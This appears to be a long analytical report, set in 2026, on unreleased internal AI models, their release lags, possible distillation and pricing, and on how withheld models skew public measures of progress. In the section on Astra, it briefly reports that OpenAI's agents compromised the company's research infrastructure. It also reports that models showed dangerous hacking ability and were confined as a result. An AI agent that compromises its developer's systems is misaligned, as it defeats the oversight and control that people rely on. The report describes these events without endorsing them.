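Anthropic has not disclosed either model's parameter count, design or training methods. It may have distilled the Preview into a smaller model and sold that, but it has not confirmed this. Distillation would fit the lower price, and Anthropic had used the Preview for more than three months by June.

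A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* expected the Preview to have about five times as many active parameters as Opus because it cost about five times as much. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5, which costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, would have about two-fifths as many active parameters as the Preview.

That reasoning assumes that Anthropic earns the same margin on every model. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, an outsider guesses that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, twice the guess for Opus 4.8, and arrives at gross margins of 83 to 89% for the two models. At 83%, Mythos 5 would cost Anthropic $17 to run for every $100 of sales. At the Preview's prices, the same usage of the same model would bring in $250, a margin of 93%. On these guesses, Anthropic could have cut the price by 60% without changing the model.

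The Preview's price also gives outsiders little information about its cost. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so many of the organisations that used the Preview were not paying $125.

More efficient serving could also explain the lower price, since a model on general sale can use its chips more fully than one reserved for some 50 organisations. Newer chips with more memory would also lower the cost of serving. Or Mythos 5 could be the Preview's pretrained model after a few more months of reinforcement learning, which would explain a modest improvement but not, by itself, a lower price. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

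Later prices don't settle the matter. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's base price in September, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for rereading text the model had already processed. In November, Anthropic lowered the base price to $8 for input and $40 for output with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), and charged the same for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5 costs as much as Opus 4.8 despite being much stronger. Anthropic seems to set a price for each product line and keep it for a while, which further weakens the link between a model's price and its size.

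Price per token is also a poor measure of what customers spend. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task matters more, and that the Preview offsets much of its fivefold price by solving problems in fewer tokens.

### Whether Opus 5 was a student of Fable 5

Of these models, Opus 5 looks most like a student. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents it as close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price, $5 for input and $25 for output. It scored one point higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it averaged $2.03 per task on that index, against Fable 5's $2.75. That is only about a quarter less despite the halved price, so Opus 5 probably used around one and a half times as many tokens. On CursorBench, a programming test, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task,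 and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32.

*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 5 with Distilled Fable-Level Performance*, an online news digest, attributes this to Anthropic's "advanced model distillation techniques" but gives no source or evidence. Anthropic has not said that it distilled Opus 5 from Fable 5.

Anthropic's only disclosure is a phrase in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material, next to web text and other datasets. The phrase doesn't show that Fable 5 or any other stronger model taught Opus 5, because it also appears in the system cards for Mythos 5 and for the Preview, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had trained. The models that wrote text for the Preview were therefore presumably weaker than it was. The phrase also doesn't specify how much of the data was synthetic or what it was for.

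The timing at least makes a Mythos-class teacher possible. Opus 5's training text runs to May 2026, so some of its training happened in the twelve weeks before its launch on 24 July. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos-class models since February. An outside company would have had much less time. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which was too short to collect its outputs, train a model and release it. That objection doesn't apply to Anthropic, which would have been using its own model as the teacher.

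*Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 recalls facts less well than Fable 5 and makes them up more often. This would also fit with Opus 5 having learned from a teacher model, since students usually fail to learn rare facts, but any smaller model would show the same weakness with or without a teacher.

Opus 5's strengths are harder to trace to Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Opus 5 can hardly have copied this skill from Fable 5, which lacked it. The skill more likely came from reinforcement learning or some other change to Opus 5's own training. Opus 5 may still have had a teacher, since a developer can distil a model and then train it further, but distillation alone is a poor explanation of its performance.

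A Mythos-class model probably wrote or graded part of Opus 5's training data, because Anthropic had such a model available, the method is routine, and the result would be worth a lot of money. The stronger claim that Opus 5 owes its performance to Fable 5 is unsupported.

Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommended Fable 5, the larger model, for customers' most advanced projects, including work it might do alone for days. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* raises the possibility that current benchmarks miss some of the difference between the two models.

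### How far ahead the Preview was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

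Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had argued that the models were about equally good. Testers had run several benchmarks on an early version of the Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning the best models already scored about as high as possible.

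Most of those benchmarks measure skill at exploiting known flaws, and the Preview's lead in finding flaws is unclear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that had already been through several AI scanners, the Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

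The difference between the two skills is evidence about what caused the jump. Anthropic described the Preview's hacking ability as a direct result of its general ability with software. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* suggests instead that the Preview was probably the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and that this mattered more than a larger pretraining run.

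Opus 5 later provided a partial test, because Anthropic deliberately left cyber tasks out of its training. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. General ability therefore seems to account for much of the skill of finding flaws, while exploiting them seems to require something else, perhaps practice or greater size, since Mythos 5 may well be the larger model. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, so the Preview's record on exploits is weak evidence for the benefits of a larger pretraining run.

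### What a chart of public models would have missed

Between April and June, a chart of cyber ability that included only publicly available models would have understated the frontier. On Epoch AI's central estimates, those models were two or three months ahead of the old trend once GPT-5.5 was out, while including the Preview put the frontier about seven months ahead. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller than the estimated four or five months.

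A chart of public models would not have shown the jump in hacking ability in June either, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and so gets similar scores on those tests. Opus 4.8 scored less than half as much as Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench. The chart would have shown a jump in programming and office work on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on general sale. That was nine weeks after Anthropic had announced a model of the same class and fifteen weeks after its staff had started using one.

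Researchers could include the Preview in their analyses because its scores were public. Anthropic published scores in April, and so did the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models. In one of the institute's simulated networks, the Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model had ever completed it. Researchers could use these figures to date the jump correctly, but they could not check them without access to the model.

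*Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that several independent testers still could not properly evaluate Fable 5 in June, after it went on general sale, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score recorded for Fable 5 would have been partly or wholly Opus 4.8's work. Other testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic had begun to store all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days.

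## Unreleased research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, late 2026

Claude Mythos Preview had a name, a price and a system card before the public could use a comparable model. From August 2026, outsiders learned of several other internal models mainly through the mathematics they produced. A proof is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it without access to the model. Most of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. But a correct proof doesn't show which model found it or how much help the model had, so the descriptions in the table come from the companies and journalists.

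| Date in 2026 | Result | Description of the model | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 7 August | Ten open problems in mathematics and computer science | Internal OpenAI model | Probably GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| 10 August | Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | "Unreleased research version of Claude" | Unknown |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | "Significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" | Unknown |
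| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Non-public Anthropic model | Unknown |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased "research" version of Claude | None by 24 November |
| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Internal version of Gemini 4 | Unknown |

### OpenAI's model after Astra

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, relayed news that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems, including questions about quantum games, infinite groups and the lattices used in cryptography. The model was probably GPT-6 Astra, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) credits Astra with results in the same fields. If so, Astra was doing research mathematics at least 27 days before its release.

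OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to subscribers and developers over the following days. Five days after the release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including this one and the Riemann hypothesis.

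OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for an unreleased model. OpenAI began training it on 28 August and started using it for this work on 1 September, two days before Astra went on sale. Astra's release ended its own release lag but not the capability gap, because OpenAI was already running a better model internally. Training continued during the work, and OpenAI moved its agents to an improved version partway through.

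The company published no scores for the model and said only that its benchmark performance was unprecedented. Existing tests might not have shown much improvement over Astra, which had already scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

OpenAI gave no release date in its announcement but presented the result as a sign of "what to expect from upcoming models". GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November and may have come from the same training run, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

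### Claude research versions and Model 2

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a function governing how prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On 10 August Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the remaining zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. The company said the same technique could not prove the whole hypothesis.

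Four days later, Anthropic's August risk report described two more internal models. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a smaller improvement than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal tests. This is the best-measured capability gap among these cases, although outsiders can't run the test.

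Reports differ slightly on why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release it. Gizchina reports that Model 2 showed no new warning signs but had not completed the usual pre-release tests. Both can be true, since a company has little reason to finish release testing on a model it doesn't intend to sell. It isn't known whether Model 2 was also the research version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

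On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he had found the proof late on 15 November and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

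The evidence that the model was unreleased is weaker than the evidence for the proof. Neither Associated Press nor The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) identifies the version of Claude, and Anthropic didn't respond to either outlet's request for comment. Mills reported four days later that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version. That is plausible because Anthropic had used such a version on the same subject in August. But Alpöge described working with Claude for months, so he may have used several versions, including released ones.

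### A startup's proof and Google's

A model described as "non-public" may still be available to a few customers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture holds, roughly, that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. Because an outside company was using the model, it was not unreleased in the strict sense. It could have been a Mythos model, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, in which case the proof adds nothing to what was already known about Anthropic's internal models.

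Google's case is the weakest evidence of a capability gap. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, that used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove part of a set of predictions in number theory. Customers had been able to use Gemini 4 Argon since October. The internal version might be a stronger model, or much the same model with more time to think and tools suited to mathematics.

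### How much the number of agents explains

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents running at once. They found the proof after 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. The whole effort, which also covered other famous problems, used about 300 billion. Willison calculated that those 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

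Running many agents can make up for a weaker model. Suppose a single agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. A hundred agents working separately would succeed about 1% of the time, and 10,000 would succeed 63% of the time. OpenAI's agents instead shared their findings within groups, and staff passed the best ideas between groups. The method works when success is easy to recognise, as it is for a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI didn't report giving Astra the same number of agents and the same 88 hours, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the better model.

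Smaller runs also produced strong results. Nearly 100 OpenAI agents took about 50 hours to settle a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Claude's August result took about 31 million output tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total, and its second session used about 60 agents. At Mythos 5's price, the output would have cost around $1,550. The size of the run is a poor explanation for that result, though a public model might have managed it too.

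People also helped. Alpöge chose the direction of the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and such a rumour is useful information about where to look.

How much OpenAI learned from others is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on the Euler equations, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the company's model had solved its version of the Euler problem by quite different means. According to the same report, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI said it had not looked at their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data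 from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The proof is weaker evidence of the model's own ability the closer its method was to existing work.

### Astra inside OpenAI

OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models by 20 July, 45 days before it released Astra. That month it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it confined Astra to more secure research systems after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), while other models used most of the freed capacity. Security problems therefore caused part of Astra's release lag. The 45-day figure is only a rough estimate of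 that lag, because OpenAI hasn't said when the finished model was first usable.

Staff still found the early access valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, posted on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that it had raised productivity so much that his team had brought some planned releases forward by six months, from mid-2027 to the company's autumn developer conference. Liberty (2026) quotes the post in *Living One Model Ahead* and asks whether such a lead grows faster than rivals can catch up.

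Sottiaux was promoting a model that had gone on sale two days earlier, and he gave no measurements. His statement covers only "some" product plans, and a plan can move up six months because the original schedule was cautious. The statement is good evidence that staff used Astra heavily before customers could, but it doesn't reliably show how much faster the company was moving.

OpenAI's own figures are more precise but harder to connect with Astra. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of researchers more than $7,000. Agents in the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. This doesn't mean that research was going 3.1 times faster, because people still had to step in on more than half of the successful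 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

These figures cover all of OpenAI's coding agents and come from the weeks when Astra was restricted, so older models, including released ones, may have done much of the work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had grown considerably since 2025.

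### The release debate

By late November, the companies were considering whether to release some models at all. Mills's sources said in the 24 November report that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. According to the report, though, the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. It includes no scores. "Far more powerful" is a stronger claim than "somewhat more capable", the phrase in Anthropic's August risk report. The gap may have widened over those three months, or the sources may have used looser language.

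The sources described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones. Under one proposal, the companies would never release their strongest models, but outsiders would benefit from products in fields such as science and mathematics. Outsiders would then have to judge the models from products and published results.

In their replies to Mills, the companies did not dispute that the stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt it.

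### Whether the models are larger, or teachers

The cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic had better models than the ones they sold, and that customers waited for Astra. They don't show that the unreleased models were larger. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits that model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This suggests that OpenAI had done something new in pretraining, but the change could as easily have been better data or methods as more parameters.

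The Navier–Stokes model was ready for work four days after the stated start of its training, too soon for a full pretraining run. The stated start was probably when OpenAI began further training of a model it had already pretrained. That model could have been Astra's base model or a new, larger one.

Anthropic's spokesperson gave the clearest hint of a new base model, telling Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. The remark shows that Anthropic had planned another pretraining run, but not how large the run was or whether the resulting model had anything to do with the Riemann proof.

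The mathematical announcements also don't describe any of these models as teachers. A model can help build its successor without teaching it, for example by writing a researcher's code or finding a fault in a training run, and most of the internal use that OpenAI describes is like this. One possible exception is a category in OpenAI's figures that covers agents building both code and datasets. If those datasets included training text or graded answers that the agents wrote, the agents were acting as teachers, but the figures don't separate datasets from code.

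## What the cases share and how long models are held back

The table compares the main cases and labels each reason and piece of evidence as stated, reported or inferred. The release lag runs from the first known internal use or from the nearest published date.

| Larger or stronger model | Sold beside or after it | Ever public? | Reason for holding it back | Evidence that it taught | Release lag |
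|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.5 Flash | Yes, before Flash | Not held back | Stated | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | October Sonnet | Never | Too little gain for its cost (reported) | Reported; Amodei's denial probably covers it | Never released |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Six students | Yes, with the students | Not held back | Stated | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Yes, then withdrawn | Cost of running it (stated) | Reported, without a source | 5 to 6 months after an initial round of training (reported) |
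| Llama 4 Behemoth | Maverick, Scout | Never | Weak results (reported) | Stated | Never released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fable 5, Opus 5 | Selected partners only | Hacking ability (stated) | Inferred | 42 days, to partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Security problems (stated) | None | About 45 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Fable 5 | No | Testing unfinished, no plan to sell (reported) | None | Not released |
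| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | None given | None | In use from 1 September 2026 |

Behemoth is the only model here that its developer both described as a teacher and never released. Gemini 1.5 Pro and R1 were teachers too, but anyone could use them. Claude 3.5 Opus and GPT-4.5 attracted most of the speculation about secret teachers, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed. The table omits the teacher of Google's Gemma 3 because Google hasn't named it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever released.

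### Reasons and the traces they leave

Companies rarely give a full reason for holding a model back, and several reasons can apply at once. Outsiders can still test possible reasons, because each implies something different about prices, dates and later releases.

A developer can still sell a good model that is very expensive to serve by charging a high price, then withdraw it once a cheaper model performs almost as well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If a company never sells such a model, it should come out later, when better chips make it affordable to serve, perhaps after further training and under another name. There is no sign that this happened with Claude 3.5 Opus.

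When a model disappoints, the company never puts it on sale. It stops mentioning the model and starts a new training run for its next large one, which fits what is known of both Anthropic and Meta. At the time, it is hard to tell whether a company held a model back because it disappointed or because it cost too much to run, since the company weighs a model's gains against its running costs. This becomes easier to tell after a year or two, because falling costs can make an expensive model worth releasing but not a poor one.

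Delays for safety are the easiest to document because a company that holds a model back for safety usually wants people to know. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not put on general sale. The model it sold two months later was restricted mainly in the subjects Anthropic had called dangerous. The filters also caught harmless requests, which made the product worse but let the company release it sooner.

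A government can also ask a developer to delay a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A staged release looks much the same from outside when a company is short of chips, so it is poor evidence of the reason on its own.

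Keeping an advantage is the hardest motive to detect, because a company that has it gains nothing by talking about the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole use of a system that speeds up research has strong reason to guard it. Such a company's products would probably improve faster than its public models could explain, and its restrictions would probably cover whatever would help a rival. Both have happened to some extent. Sottiaux said that Astra had sped up OpenAI's product work before Astra was released. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers about building advanced AI, though a company worried about safety would restrict the same subject.

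OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is evidence against this motive. OpenAI rates the model "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, and a company determined to keep that ability to itself would not have sold the model. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI calls it the first such model the company is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an internal model had reached the same level earlier.

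Some models are held back because they are unfinished. Their delay should be fairly short, and the released version should be better than the one staff first used. Mythos Preview partly fits this pattern, since its partners received a much stronger version in April than the early one several testers had used. Unfinished work probably accounts for some of the Preview's six-week delay, and Anthropic's worries about hacking for the rest.

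### Measuring the lag

The measured length of a release lag depends on which dates an outsider picks. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal for compulsory waiting periods, annawang (2026) points out that the waiting period could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the company deploys. Measuring a release lag, such as the Preview's 42 days, involves the same choice.

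A delay also has several possible end dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on releases of downloadable models, recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the day customers can use it on the developer's servers, the day they can download it, and the day a particular kind of user can run it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on 16 July, then released the files for download eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so the fourth date has not arrived for many people.

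The Preview's system card gives the exact day when internal use began, but other documents are vaguer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes what its engineers did in "prerelease testing", including a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours, but does not say when the testing began. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long. Even a legal study of the subject, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, says only that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have been used internally before release.

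Where internal dates are missing, release dates give a rough check on how long models are held back. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that. If the company finished each update only after releasing the previous model, it held the update back for less time than the interval between the two releases. But it may work on several versions at once, in which case it could have held an update back for longer.

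Researchers have compiled some data across companies, but it measures other delays:

- GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analyses 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It measures how much later a model reached Europe than other places.
- *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the time that outside evaluators had with models before release. Each such period is a minimum for the release lag, since the model must have been usable by then. Its compiler relied on research by Claude Opus 4.6 with spot checks, and left out models whose testing time is not public.
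- Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares the best downloadable models with the best closed ones on sale since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Companies could easily disclose how long they hold models back. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally, either publicly or in the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. The date a company first used a model would fit under usage. If companies put that date only in the private reports, regulators would know the lag but the public would not.

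### Weeks or doublings

In September 2026, a public dispute began over how long companies hold back models before release. One side estimated that companies hold back updates to an existing model for two to six weeks, and models from a new pretraining run for one to three months. The other side argued that months are the wrong unit for measuring the delay when progress is speeding up.

The few known dates roughly support the estimate. Mythos Preview reached its partners after six weeks, and Astra took a little over six. The general public waited fifteen weeks for a model of the Preview's class, slightly longer than the upper estimate, but Anthropic had an unusual reason for that delay. These are also only the cases that companies chose to date, and they can't include unreleased models, so a model held back for a year would be missing from the record until the year ended.

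The objection about units is also right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model's ability, measured for example by the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles at a steady rate. The best internal model is then ahead of the public one by a factor of

2^(release lag ÷ doubling time)

If ability doubles every twelve months, a six-month lag puts the internal model ahead of the released one by a factor of about 1.4. If ability doubles every three months, a six-week lag gives the same factor. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, and the lag for Astra was about six weeks. Customers were therefore closer to the frontier in 2026 only if the doubling time had fallen by less than a factor of four. The two sides of the September dispute were answering different questions. A company planning when to buy a new model needs to know the lag in weeks, while a regulator who wants to know how far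 internal models are ahead of public ones needs the ratio.

### Delayed training is not a release lag

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic postponed the start of training, not a release, although the headline of Fortune's report was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models remained available.

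An invented timetable shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the model would have started training in mid-November, become usable inside the company in mid-March and gone on sale in mid-May. A six-week delay moves these dates to the end of December, April and June, but the release lag is still two months. The capability gap might even shrink for a while, because Anthropic can go on releasing models it has already trained while its next internal model is delayed.

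Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay will set Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. More tangibly, Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. If the delay is real, Anthropic's next generation of models will take longer to arrive, but the prices and availability of the current one won't change.

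Some waiting periods apply to a model's internal use. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on better models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This wait does not postpone the model's release. Under a stricter proposal by annawang, a developer would file a fingerprint of the model with an auditor and then use the model only for safety testing for a set period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, while training continued. Such a rule would shorten the lag between internal use and release by making internal use start later, and a company that released its model on the day the wait ended would have no lag.

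She decided against making developers stop training during the wait, partly because training methods would keep improving during a pause, so the next model could make a larger jump afterward. The same could happen after Anthropic's delay, which would then set the company back by less than six weeks.

### Whether the gap will widen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2026 that the gap will grow by default, because releasing a model is becoming more burdensome and less rewarding for the leading company. Before a release, the company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure deployment with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from research. He also expects models to begin fully replacing some office workers within a year or two. Each release could then provoke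 the public or the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

Patel thinks a company would earn more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling slightly more of today's models. He supports this with estimates from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems generate about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

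These are an investor's estimates, and Anthropic has not published such figures. Even if they are right, they show only that Anthropic uses Claude heavily, not that it uses models unavailable to customers. Much of that work may run on Claude models already on sale.

Researchers tend to agree with Patel. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another version of Field and colleagues' interview study, 20 participants clearly said what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Besides revenue, participants named leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about results as pressures towards openness.

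Competition is the strongest argument against Patel's forecast. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's figure for downloadable models is shorter, at four months, although Epoch AI thinks it understates the true gap whenever closed companies are holding something back. A company that stopped improving its public models for half a year would probably be selling something customers could get elsewhere for less. This limit may weaken if rivals improve partly by distilling public models, as the White House has alleged of Kimi K3, because holding models back would then slow the rivals too.

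The need for revenue also gives developers a reason to release models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Only customers and investors can pay for that. Investors may be willing to wait for revenue, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pretraining delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence.

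Chips also cost nearly as much idle as busy, so a company with chips it can't use itself should want to sell access to its best model. But if that model does useful research, the company can keep all its chips busy without customers. The estimates in the leaked letter, if they are right, suggest that Anthropic is moving toward using its chips this way.

The weak point in the revenue argument is that a company needs a good product, not necessarily its best model. How good the product must be depends on what rivals sell, so a leader that is three months ahead can hold back its newest model for about three months and still match them. If every leading company held back at once, for instance because a law or shared safety rule required it, competition would no longer limit the gap.

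The gap in ability will therefore probably widen if progress keeps speeding up, even if the lag stays at six weeks. It is less clear that the lag itself will grow. The incentives Patel describes are plausible, but the known lags in 2026 were shorter than GPT-4's, and OpenAI was willing to sell a model it considered able to speed up AI research. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model is an early test of whether the lag is growing. If it became GPT-6.2 Astra, its lag was two to three months, within the September estimate. If it did not, OpenAI had held it back for more than three months by early December.

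## How unreleased models distort public measures of progress

Most public measures of AI progress date a model by the day customers could first use it. A model that its developer had already been using for months therefore appears late, and one that was never released doesn't appear at all. As a result, AI can look less capable than it is inside the companies, progress can look slower or faster than it is there, and analysts can credit that progress to the wrong cause.

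### How much ability a release lag hides

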